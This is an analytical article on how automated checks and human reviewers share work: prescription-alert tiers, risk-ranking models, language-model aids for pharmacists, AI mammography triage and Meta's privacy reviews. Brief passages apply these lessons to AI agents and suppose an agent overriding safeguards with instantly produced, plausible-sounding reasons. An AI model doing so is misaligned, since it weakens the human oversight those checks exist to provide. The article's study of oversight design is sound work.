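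There is little evidence on whether the warnings help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight controlled studies of interaction warnings, with 43,413 patients. The warnings changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted, though the results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a substantial benefit or some harm. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed a broader range of alerts but found more positive results, with seven of ten studies reporting better patient outcomes.

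### Three tiers at a Shanghai eye and ENT hospital

The Eye & ENT Hospital of Fudan University issued 2,559,342 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024, or about 7,000 a day. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the 123,914 that the hospital's software flagged as irrational, meaning they broke a rule on matters such as dose, quantity or the match between drug and diagnosis.

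| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or document a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.91% |
| All | | 123,914 | 40,877 | 32.99% |

"Stopped" here means the hospital did not issue the prescription after review. Doctors had revised 86% of the stopped prescriptions, so most of these patients presumably got a corrected version. The 106 mandatory-tier prescriptions that went out had presumably been revised too, since doctors had no other way to proceed under the design.

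Firmer warnings probably get more compliance, but the last column can't show how much more, because the tiers covered different kinds of problem. Warnings about dose, frequency and quantity were mostly in the middle tier. The hospital had downgraded warnings about indications, where the drug doesn't match the recorded diagnosis, to reminders. The hospital stopped 67.8% of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged for indication.

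A doctor can correct a wrong dose in seconds. But a warning that a drug doesn't match the diagnosis may mean only that the doctor worded the diagnosis differently from the package insert. *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a source of false alarms at a hospital in Chongqing. Doctors might have overridden most of these warnings in any tier that allowed it.

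A fairer test would give doctors the same warnings with and without tiers. Paterno and colleagues came closer by comparing two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction checking service. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, doctors accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34% of them at the hospital without. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and a hard stop would also produce a rate of exactly 100%, whether or not doctors agreed with the warning.

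Making a warning harder to override doesn't necessarily change a doctor's mind. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated drug combination had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors still went ahead in 111 of 170 cases. The patients' records showed no incidents from these combinations, which suggests that many of the overrides were reasonable, but 111 cases are too few to rule out a harm rate of 2% or so.

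Hard stops also cause harm when they are wrong. Bell and colleagues describe a warning, almost a hard stop, that delayed urgent treatment for four patients. The same trade-off applies to rules that deny an AI agent certain actions outright, although a blocked agent can often wait with less harm than a sick patient can.

### Thirty seconds for the pharmacist

*Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* (Qin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chinese rules issued in 2018 make pharmacists responsible for reviewing every prescription before the hospital dispenses it. At the eye hospital, software did the first check, and a pharmacist became involved only when a doctor disputed a middle-tier warning.

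The doctor first typed a reason for keeping the prescription. If no pharmacist was online, the hospital then issued it. Otherwise, a pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond. The hospital issued the prescription if the pharmacist approved it or didn't respond in time, which makes this a default-allow rule. If the pharmacist refused it, the doctor could either revise it or have it issued anyway by documenting a reason for rejecting the refusal.

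Only 1,384 prescriptions took this route, 1.1% of those flagged.

| Outcome of the pharmacist's review | Prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|
| No response within 30 seconds | 295 | 74 |
| Approved | 868 | 29 |
| Disapproved, and the doctor accepted this | 160 | 137 |
| Disapproved, and the doctor rejected this | 60 | 2 |
| Recorded separately as "refused" | 1 | 1 |

Pharmacists ran out of time in 21% of these cases. Outpatient clinics have a reason for haste, since the patient is usually waiting, but the 30-second limit left pharmacists little time to open the record and check the doctor's reason for overriding the warning. Even among the mostly routine orders at the Mayo Clinic, a quarter took pharmacists longer than 30 seconds.

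The time-outs also show a weakness in measuring success by the share of prescriptions stopped. The hospital did not issue 25% of the prescriptions that timed out, compared with 16% of those that a pharmacist decided on, so this measure makes a time-out look more effective than a pharmacist's review. Since a time-out was supposed to release the prescription, doctors presumably changed or withdrew the 74 that timed out and were not issued.

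Doctors documented reasons for 25,844 disputed prescriptions, but only about one in nineteen went to a pharmacist. Pharmacists objected to about a fifth of those they decided on. At the same rate, they would have raised about 5,000 more objections to the 24,460 they never saw. The true number could be quite different, because doctors may have prescribed differently when no pharmacist was online. These figures exclude anything pharmacists caught later, when they dispensed the drugs.

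The hospital stopped only 3.06% of the prescriptions with a documented reason, compared with 40.87% of the flagged prescriptions without one. The design makes this gap almost inevitable, because doctors give a reason in order to keep the prescription, so the gap doesn't show that the reasons were good or that anyone found them persuasive. If all the reasons were for middle-tier warnings, as the workflow implies, doctors gave one for 38% of those warnings, and the hospital stopped about 85% of the prescriptions behind the rest. The middle tier therefore mainly prompted doctors who agreed with the warning to fix their prescriptions, and did little to check doctors who disagreed.

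A written reason is more useful if somebody reads it. At Leuven, a pharmacist who read "no concurrent therapy" could check the record and find the few cases in which it was untrue. At Hokkaido, doctors chose "others" for nearly every override, even though they had just contacted a pharmacist. Writing a reason takes a doctor some time, which may discourage careless overrides. An AI agent can produce a plausible reason almost instantly, so requiring one would discourage its careless overrides less.

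### A children's overdose that the rules missed

The most common problem the eye hospital's software found in 2024 was the dose of a steroid nasal spray, mometasone furoate. Until April the software found almost none of these cases, because the same number meant different things on the prescribing form and in the review software.

The package insert recommends one spray in each nostril for children aged 3 to 11 and two in each nostril for adults. The prescribing form had a default dose of 2, meaning two sprays in each nostril, but the review software treated the 2 as the total for both nostrils. When a doctor left the default in place for a young child, the software passed it as two sprays in total, the recommended dose for a child, when the prescription was actually for four.

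From January to March, the software flagged between two and four doses of this spray a month. Pharmacists noticed the mismatch and revised the rule on April 15. The software flagged 1,799 prescriptions for the spray in April and 3,022 in May. By the end of the year it had flagged 17,729, and the hospital had stopped 85% of them. If the error was as common before the revision as after it, the software missed roughly 7,000 such prescriptions for children in the first three and a half months of the year. The hospital did not study patient outcomes, so it is unknown whether the extra sprays harmed any children.

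Better staffing of the pharmacist's queue would not have caught these prescriptions, because only flagged prescriptions could enter it. The hospital's main measure would not have revealed them either. Tang and colleagues report that the share of prescriptions that were rational rose from 95.23% to 96.79% once they excluded the stopped ones. But the measure counts any prescription the software doesn't flag as rational, so until April it counted every unflagged overdose as rational. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked unflagged prescriptions against a clinical standard, so they cannot say how many errors the system misses besides the spray error, which somebody happened to find.

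The spray also distorts the comparison between tiers. It accounts for 37% of the prescriptions the hospital stopped that year. If all the spray warnings were in the middle tier, removing them would lower the share of flagged prescriptions stopped in that tier from 54% to about 43%. The overall share of flagged prescriptions the hospital stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, largely because the software had started flagging a common mistake that doctors readily corrected.

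From June to December the software still flagged about 1,800 of these prescriptions a month, so the form seems to have kept offering the adult dose for children. A safe default would fill in the right dose for the patient's age. This would prevent most of these errors and spare doctors from responding to thousands of warnings about a number they had not typed.

### Sending the whole middle tier to a pharmacist

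The Children's Hospital of Fudan University, also in Shanghai, gives its pharmacists much more control. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with seven warning levels that lead to three outcomes.

Levels 1 to 5 cover low-risk problems. The doctor sees a prompt and the order goes through. Level 6 covers intermediate risks, such as a dose outside the usual range but below the maximum, or a drug whose dose needs adjusting because the child's kidneys work poorly. The doctor has to give a reason and a pharmacist has to approve the order. If the pharmacist rejects it, the order goes back to the doctor with an explanation. Level 7 covers doses above the maximum, life-threatening allergies and other clear dangers, and the system blocks the order until the doctor changes it.

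Doctors at both hospitals have to justify a middle-tier prescription, but at the children's hospital the justification doesn't release it. Level 6 covers about 4% of prescriptions, or more than 7,000 a month. At two minutes each, the roughly 230 a day would take nearly eight hours. Ward pharmacists cover the daytime and an on-call pharmacist covers the night, so someone should be available to answer at any hour.

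The eye hospital's pharmacists saw about 115 disputed prescriptions a month. If they had reviewed every prescription for which a doctor gave a reason, they would have had about 70 a day, less than a third of the load at the children's hospital. The size of the queue alone therefore can't explain the 30-second rule. The eye hospital may have had fewer pharmacists to spare, or its disputes may have come in bursts during clinic hours.

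The children's system can use information that the Leuven software lacked. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a doctor prescribed a standard dose of an allergy drug for a five-year-old with badly impaired kidneys. The system found the child's latest test result, stopped the order and recommended a lower dose. It can also flag a dose that is too low. It stopped an order for an antibiotic at 20 milligrams per kilogram because the child had bacterial meningitis and the recommended dose for that is 40.

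Senior pharmacists checked each entry in the drug database. As a final test before a rule went live, staff ran it on a simulated patient, whose age, weight and illnesses they could change, and accepted it if it executed without errors. This test can catch a rule that fails to run, but it can easily miss one that runs without errors on a misunderstood number, so the eye hospital's old nasal-spray rule could have passed.

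It is also unclear whether doctors can override the hard stop. Wu and colleagues write that level 7 orders are not allowed under any circumstances, but also that doctors can override the system with a pharmacist's approval. They have no data on how often doctors override it or how many alerts are false alarms.

### Falling alert counts and falling harm

The main evidence that the children's system works is that level 6 alerts became less common. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the quarterly rates since late 2018. The curve falls by about 0.57 percentage points a quarter at first, then flattens near 3.7% by mid-2023. These numbers imply a starting rate of about 9%. The flattening shows only that the rate stopped falling, though Wu and colleagues call the later level "an optimal performance baseline".

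Doctors may have made fewer mistakes. The system shows them a recommended dose as they write the order, and repeated corrections could have taught them the usual ranges. But pharmacists were also changing the rules during the study. When a doctor supplied evidence for a treatment that the database didn't cover, pharmacists could add it, and similar orders would then stop producing alerts. That may be a sensible way to remove false alarms, but it lowers the number of alerts without making patients safer. The mix of patients may also have changed, and the study has no comparison hospital.

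This effect could be large. Qin and colleagues report that software at a hospital in Chengdu flagged 547,499 inpatient orders in 2022 and 79,514 in 2024, out of slightly more than two million each year. Between those years the hospital introduced a new review process and trained its doctors, but it also rewrote its rules extensively. One change addressed repeated painkiller warnings for patients whose records still listed stomach bleeding after it had stopped. Another moved prescriptions without a clear indication from the advance check to a later review by pharmacists.

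The share of flagged orders that doctors changed rose from 8.59% in 2022 to 31.86% in 2024, which Qin and colleagues present as an improvement. Multiplying each share by that year's number of flags gives about 47,000 changed orders in 2022 and 25,000 in 2024, so the number of corrections fell by about half. This drop is good news if doctors were making fewer errors, but if the new rules also let some errors through, part of it reflects harm that the hospital no longer detects.

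At the Chongqing hospital, prescription alerts rose from 115,452 in 2021 to 196,179 in 2024, and Gui and colleagues also interpret their results as a success. Either interpretation could be right, because a better system might produce fewer alerts by preventing mistakes or more by detecting them. To distinguish between these effects, a hospital could run an unchanged copy of its old rules on new orders without showing doctors the alerts. If the old rules also flagged fewer orders each year, the cause would have to be a change in doctors' prescribing or the mix of patients. The old rules would still miss whatever they had missed at the start.

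## Software that ranks cases for experts, in pharmacy and breast screening

Screening rules and prescription warnings compare each order with a fixed standard, so on a busy day they can flag more orders than pharmacists have time to review. When software instead ranks cases by estimated risk, experts work down the list until their time runs out. Their workload is known in advance, but they don't know how much harm there is in the cases they never reach.

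### How a ranking model works

Developers begin with past cases whose outcomes they know. They describe each case using facts that will also be available for future cases, such as a patient's age and number of drugs. A program then finds combinations of those facts that were more common in the cases that ended in harm, and uses them to give each new case a risk score. The developers test the scores on past cases they held back. Staff capacity sets the cut-off, so a team that can review 50 cases reviews the 50 with the highest scores.

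A common measure of a ranking's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random ordering, and 1 is perfect. When harm is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the AUROC is good. King, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, trained models on 5.8 million drug orders from a University of Illinois hospital, where clinicians had withdrawn 0.5% of the orders as mistakes. The best model had an AUROC of 0.80. At a cut-off where one in ten flagged orders had been withdrawn, it found about 20% of all the withdrawn orders.

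Applied to all 5.8 million orders, that cut-off would give reviewers about 57,000 to read, or 1%. They would find 5,700 of the withdrawn orders, or 20%, and miss the other 23,000. That is twenty times as many as they would find by reading the same number of orders at random.

The outcome a model is trained to predict also limits what it can find. King and colleagues trained theirs on orders that clinicians had withdrawn after noticing their own errors. A mistake that nobody noticed counted as a correct order, so the model learned to find the kinds of mistake that staff already catch.

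### Choosing patients at Reims

When a patient enters the hospital, the doctor may accidentally leave out a drug the patient takes at home, or change its dose. Medication reconciliation means comparing the hospital's orders with a full list of the patient's usual drugs to find these discrepancies. It takes about 50 minutes per patient. At Reims University Hospital in France, pharmacy students supervised by a pharmacist do most of this work. In 2022 they did it for 2,037 of the 47,876 patients admitted, or 4.3%, and found at least one unintended discrepancy in 536 of them.

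*A machine learning-based clinical predictive tool to identify patients at high risk* (Abdo, Gallay and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for choosing these patients. It was trained on 7,200 patients whose medications were reconciled between 2017 and 2023, of whom 2,839 had a discrepancy. The model uses 52 variables, including the ward, the time of admission and the number of drugs of each type, and combines four standard machine-learning methods by voting.

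In fivefold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four-fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, the model found 75% of the patients with discrepancies. Abdo and colleagues highlight a positive predictive value of 65% and an AUROC of 0.74, but they calculated these after removing from the test data some patients without discrepancies, namely those who most resembled patients with them. A hospital can't remove these hard cases in advance. With them left in, the positive predictive value was 52% and the AUROC 0.71.

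The more realistic test used 317 patients reconciled between November 2023 and February 2024, 93 (29%) of whom had a discrepancy. About 49 of the 110 patients the model ranked highest had one, compared with 23 of 110 whom pharmacists picked at random. Abdo and colleagues report this as a 113% improvement. But a random 110 should include about 32 patients with a discrepancy, and would include 23 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Compared with the expected 32, the model's improvement is about 50%, which would still be useful.

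The test gives one point on the trade-off between hours and missed cases. The other points in the table are estimates. They assume that the scores of patients with and without discrepancies follow two overlapping bell curves, spaced to match the result for 110 patients.

| Patients reconciled, from the top | Hours | Patients with a discrepancy found | Missed | Hours per additional patient found |
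|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 26 | 67 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 92 | 49 | 44 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 167 | 74 | 19 | 3.0 |
| All 317 | 264 | 93 | 0 | 5.1 |

Each additional patient found takes more time than the last, because the ranking puts the most likely cases first. With random selection, the time per patient found would stay at about 2.8 hours. A hospital can't decide where to stop from the table alone, because that depends on how much harm a missed discrepancy does and what else the staff could do with the time. The model doesn't estimate that harm, only the chance of any discrepancy, however minor.

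Reims also has much less capacity than the test assumed. The top 110 were 35% of the patients in the test, while the hospital reconciled medications for 4.3% of its patients in 2022. If discrepancies were as common among unchecked patients as among checked ones, about 12,600 patients had one that year. Even with a perfect ranking, students and pharmacists could have seen only 2,037 of them, or 16%.

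Using the model would also change the data available for improving it. The training patients were a roughly random sample, in that students had no instructions about whom to choose. Abdo and colleagues plan to update the model with new reconciliations once hospitals use it. If those all come from the top of the ranking, the hospital will stop learning about patients lower down, including any whom the model wrongly scores as safe. Reserving some reconciliations for patients chosen at random would avoid this, but the hospital would find fewer discrepancies now.

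### Two reasonable scores, two lists of patients

Hospitals can also use one of several points systems written by experts. *Comparison of prioritisation algorithms for the selection of patients for medication reviews* (Korup, Almarsdóttir and Magnussen, 2023) applied two of them to the same 1,133 patients in a Danish emergency department, where one pharmacist a day reviews patients' drugs. The Medicine Risk Score is based on kidney function, the number of drugs and how risky those drugs are. The other, adapted from New Zealand's Assessment of Risk Tool, adds up points for 26 items, such as age over 75 and particular laboratory results.

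Each score put a little under 30% of patients in its higher-risk group. The two groups shared 227 patients, and another 195 were in only one group. If the scores had been unrelated, the groups would have shared about 93 patients, so the scores do measure something in common. But for those 195 patients, almost half of all those in at least one group, priority depended on which score the hospital chose.

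The study can't establish which list was better, because nobody checked all the patients for actual drug problems. Korup and colleagues used the pharmacists' choices as the standard, and the two scores picked only 38% and 33% of the patients the pharmacists selected. This is weak evidence against the scores, because the department told pharmacists to prioritize patients who had stayed longest and those whose drugs were not yet in the electronic record, and neither criterion is about clinical risk.

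The pharmacists' opinions after each review are more informative. They rated 25% of their reviews of patients with a high Medicine Risk Score as very important, compared with 10% for patients with a low one. But 15 of the 36 very important reviews were of patients with a low score, and the figure for the other score was similar, at 14. The numbers are small and the pharmacists differed in how readily they called a review important, but a department that reviewed only patients with high scores might have missed about two in five of the reviews its pharmacists valued most.

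### Pharmacists working with a language model

A ranking helps choose which cases an expert sees. A language model can also read the case and point out a specific problem, which may save more time but gives the expert an opinion to follow or resist. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this at a Shanghai teaching hospital on 213 prescriptions from late 2025. The model, Qwen3-14B, ran on the hospital's own server and received the package insert for each drug. Two pharmacists with one to two years of experience each reviewed half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with the model's alerts. Two senior pharmacists, who had not seen the results, judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

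| | Inappropriate prescriptions found | Appropriate prescriptions passed | Average pharmacist time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 of 62 (55%) | 142 of 151 (94%) | 2.33 minutes |
| Model alone | 62 of 62 (100%) | 136 of 151 (90%) | |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 of 62 (98%) | 146 of 151 (97%) | 1.12 minutes |

Wrong advice sometimes misled the pharmacists, who accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms. They also dismissed one correct alert, which was the only error they missed when using the model. But pharmacists working alone made more mistakes of both kinds, wrongly flagging nine prescriptions and missing more errors.

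The study could not test whether pharmacists overlook errors the model misses, because the model found every error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the pharmacists saved time partly because the alerts pointed them to suspect prescriptions, and warn that busy pharmacists may not check the others carefully enough. They recommend regular audits of prescriptions the model did not flag.

The model's perfect score also depends on which errors were in the sample. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug didn't suit the recorded diagnosis, which is relatively easy to check against a package insert. None of the prescriptions had a clinically significant drug interaction, and the model's output included invented or misstated interactions in several cases. Errors were also unusually common, affecting 29% of prescriptions. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 80% of the model's alerts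 were correct at that rate, but that only about 35% would be correct if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate. Pharmacists who accept a third of false alarms would then accept many more of them, and might also start dismissing alerts out of habit.

Results were less favorable for harder cases in Singapore. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists cases based on real incidents, involving fictional patients with complicated illnesses. The 40 cases contained 91 errors. Pharmacists alone correctly identified 46% of them, the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about 51%, and pharmacists with the model 61%. With so few pharmacists, the differences were not statistically significant.

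About two-thirds of the problems that the model reported on its own were not real. Pharmacists must have rejected much of its bad advice, because 57% of the problems they reported with its help were real, compared with 52% without it. The exception was dosing, where pharmacists identified 52% of errors alone but 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model's general training may not match local dosing guidelines, and cite earlier research in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. They do not report how often the model was wrong on the doses that pharmacists misjudged, so automation bias is a plausible but unproven explanation.

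### Better prescribing without fewer admissions

Finding more errors matters only if patients benefit, and most trials of software-supported medication review have not shown that they do. *Appropriateness over Numbers* (Pstrągowski, Hachlica and Izbicki, 2026) describes the pivotal trial, OPERAM, which enrolled 2,008 hospital patients with several long-term illnesses. A doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient's drugs together, which took about 97 minutes per patient. Their software applied a European list of drugs that older people should usually avoid and useful drugs they may be missing.

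The reviews reduced inappropriate prescribing. But over the next twelve months, 21.9% of the reviewed patients had a drug-related hospital admission, compared with 22.4% of the others. The estimated reduction was 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 23% reduction to a 17% increase. The largest synthesis of studies on stopping unnecessary drugs, which covered more than 300,000 older adults, also found no significant effect on deaths, falls or unplanned admissions.

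One explanation is that the software flags too many problems that don't matter for the particular patient. In one large trial, clinicians judged more than half of its recommendations unimportant. Doctors often carry out only a modest share of such recommendations. Language models may have the same difficulty. Pstrągowski and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o was good at selecting the rules relevant to a patient's drugs, but much worse at deciding whether a rule applied to that patient. In one case it recommended stopping an anti-clotting drug for someone who had recently had a clot.

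Another explanation is that reviews have to be tailored to the patient. In the synthesis, tailored programs lowered the odds of death by 21%, while general ones, such as educating doctors or giving them untailored software, had no effect. But the reduction in deaths only just reached statistical significance and came from a subgroup analysis. OPERAM's reviews were also tailored to each patient, and they did not noticeably reduce admissions.

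The benefit may also be real but too small for a trial of this size to detect. In a study of emergency medical admissions, researchers considered about 40% of adverse drug reactions avoidable. Suppose the same share of drug-related admissions is avoidable, a review identifies the cause in half of those cases, and doctors act on half of what it identifies. Drug-related admissions would then fall by a tenth, from 22.4% to about 20.2%. OPERAM's result is compatible with a reduction of that size and with no reduction.

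A better ranking would help only if it put the patients whom a review can keep out of the hospital at the top. The Reims model is designed to identify patients with discrepancies, and a patient can have several discrepancies that would never have caused an admission. Predicting who would benefit from a review is harder because it requires data on outcomes for similar patients with and without one. Pstrągowski and colleagues propose ranking older adults by the sedative and similar effects of their drugs, then giving full reviews to those at the top, but they present this as an idea to test.

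### Deciding which mammograms get a second reader

The best evidence that AI triage can work comes from breast cancer screening. European programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, which finds more cancers than a single reading but is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to select mammograms for a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

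The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of them received each score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists viewed after reading the image without the marks. They had instructions to call back every woman in the top 1% by risk for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

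In interim results from the first 80,000 women, this procedure reduced the number of readings by 44.3%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 44.2% reduction in the full trial. Both figures count readings rather than hours, and include readings at meetings where two radiologists settled difficult cases.

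The final results required two years of follow-up to find interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one. These include tumors that the radiologists missed and others that grew quickly after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the sensitivity and specificity, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

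| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers per woman was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

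Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. It rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some might have grown and become harder to treat, while others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive type of early cancer did not increase, which is somewhat reassuring. The trial wasn't designed to measure deaths.

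It also can't separate the effect of choosing which mammograms get a second reader from the effect of the scores and marks. Removing the second reader from about 90% of mammograms is unlikely, by itself, to have increased the number of cancers found. The help radiologists received in reading the images probably more than made up for the lost readings.

Other studies also found higher detection with AI, but the gains were smaller. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a trial in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by 4%, and a Korean study in which AI support for a single reader raised it by 13.8%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that detection also rose when screening programs in Denmark and Germany introduced AI, but these comparisons were not randomized.

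### What made the Swedish design work

In Sweden, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so a score that was too low meant only that the woman didn't get a second reader. At Reims, a patient below the cut-off gets no reconciliation, so a score that is too low can leave an error unexamined. If no one had read the Swedish mammograms that scored below 10, the number of readings would have fallen by about 90% instead of 44%. But Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 10% to 13% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had scored below 10. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), 60% of interval cancers had also scored below 10.

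Newer software may not remove this risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that a later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1% for the earlier version, but did not give it to any more of the interval cancers.

Only radiologists with more than two years of experience in breast imaging could read mammograms alone, and most of the sixteen radiologists read over 5,000 a year. When the software failed to process a mammogram, as happened for 342 women, two radiologists read it, as in standard screening. At the Shanghai eye hospital, by contrast, a prescription went out if no pharmacist answered in time. Screening can use the safer rule of defaulting to human review because patients aren't waiting at a counter for the result.

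Researchers could also find out which cancers the screening had missed. Biopsies confirmed the cancers that radiologists found, and Sweden's cancer registries record those diagnosed later, including in women whose mammograms had looked normal. The hospital studies of drug orders had no equivalent, because an error that everyone missed usually left no record. The software's developers also used confirmed cases to build it. They had more than 200,000 examinations with over 10,000 marked cancers, some of them visible on earlier mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal.

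The images were also unusually uniform. All four sites used the same model of mammography machine and took the same standard views, so a score meant much the same thing from one woman to the next. Nobody creates a mammogram to deceive the software, and a tumor, though it can be hard to see, doesn't change its appearance in response to the cut-off.

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says it mainly requires adding the software to existing computer systems. A region with different machines would still need to check its own scores. If 20% of its mammograms scored 10, for example, the same rule would send twice as many women's mammograms for a second reading as planned. If only 5% did, radiologists would save more time, but only one of them would read some mammograms with cancer that two would have read in the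 trial. The region might not see the effect in its interval cancers for two years.

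## Privacy review at Meta, from human reviewers to an AI first pass

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, checks more than a thousand new or changed products and data practices a month for privacy risks, and in 2025 it set out to automate most of these checks. A breast screening program can eventually learn from a cancer registry which tumors its radiologists missed, but a company has no comparable way to learn which privacy risks its reviews missed, because people often never find out that a company has misused their data.

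A product privacy review takes place before a feature launches. Reviewers examine what personal data the feature will collect, how the company will use it, and what could go wrong. Suppose a team wants to suggest friends by comparing the contact lists on users' phones. A reviewer might ask whether the feature needs the whole list, how long the company will keep it, and what happens to the numbers of people who never signed up. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* covering 2024 lists eight expectations for these reviews, such as collecting the minimum data needed for a stated purpose.

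Privacy engineers build the software that puts such decisions into effect. If Meta promises to delete something within a set time, an engineer has to make sure that every copy is deleted. Meta's engineers have also built Policy Zones, a system that restricts data to its permitted purposes. For example, Meta may not target advertising using phone numbers that people gave for account security. A restriction that stopped advertising code from reading those numbers would be a safe default.

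### What the Federal Trade Commission requires

Meta has to run these reviews because of its settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The first, in 2012, required the company, then called Facebook, to maintain a privacy program. In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had violated that settlement, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out those terms.

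Under the order, Meta must conduct a privacy review before it implements any "new or modified product, service, or practice". The review must assess the risks, the safeguards and whether users get sufficient notice, and Meta must record the decision. If a project presents a "material risk", Meta must also write a report that describes the data, the risks and any known safeguards it chose not to use, with its reasons. The order's examples include products for minors, the use of health or biometric information, and completely new products. Every quarter, a compliance officer sends these reports and a list of all other decisions to the chief executive and an independent assessor.

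The order requires a review of every project but detailed paperwork only for riskier ones. It doesn't require a person to do the review, so an automated decision could apparently satisfy the text if it really assessed the risks, safeguards and notice.

European law exempts far more. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires a full impact assessment only for processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It names three cases:

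- extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

National regulators must publish lists of other kinds of processing that need an assessment, and they may list kinds that don't. One assessment can cover a set of similar operations.

This threshold saves a lot of work, but the company decides which of its own projects meet it. If it wrongly decides that a project isn't high-risk, it writes no assessment, and a regulator may have little reason to look. Under the FTC order, the project would still appear in the quarterly list, from which the assessor could pick cases to check. Regulators' lists reduce this problem by replacing some of the judgment with questions of fact. A team can more easily disagree about whether a feature is risky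 than about whether it uses health records.

### Thousands of reviews and an unknown number of reviewers

Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month in 2024. The newer edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 a month. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, since the newer figure is for a "risk review" that includes privacy review and other checks.

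No reliable figure for the number of reviewers is public. In *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy*, Michel Protti (2025), Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, credits more than 3,000 employees with supporting the privacy program. If they split the reviews equally, each would handle about one every two months, so most of them must do other work, such as engineering. Facebook (2021) gave the FTC staffing numbers for its privacy organization in a letter, but they are blacked out in the public copy.

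The scarcity ratio is therefore unknown, though each reviewer must handle far fewer items than a hospital pharmacist does. Each item also takes much longer, since Meta's experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a privacy review could start.

### From expert teams to instant decisions

In its account of 2024, Meta describes a team of privacy experts from different departments who evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. Disagreements with the product team could go as high as the chief executive. Meta had already begun to automate parts of the process using past reviews of similar projects.

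Outside pressure had contributed to the shift toward automation. *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021) reports that the first independent assessor advised Meta to use more automation and to strengthen the privacy organization's role as an independent overseer. The 2025 changes followed the first recommendation much more closely than the second. Citing an internal post, The Information reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* that product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and that privacy teams would have less power to delay a launch.

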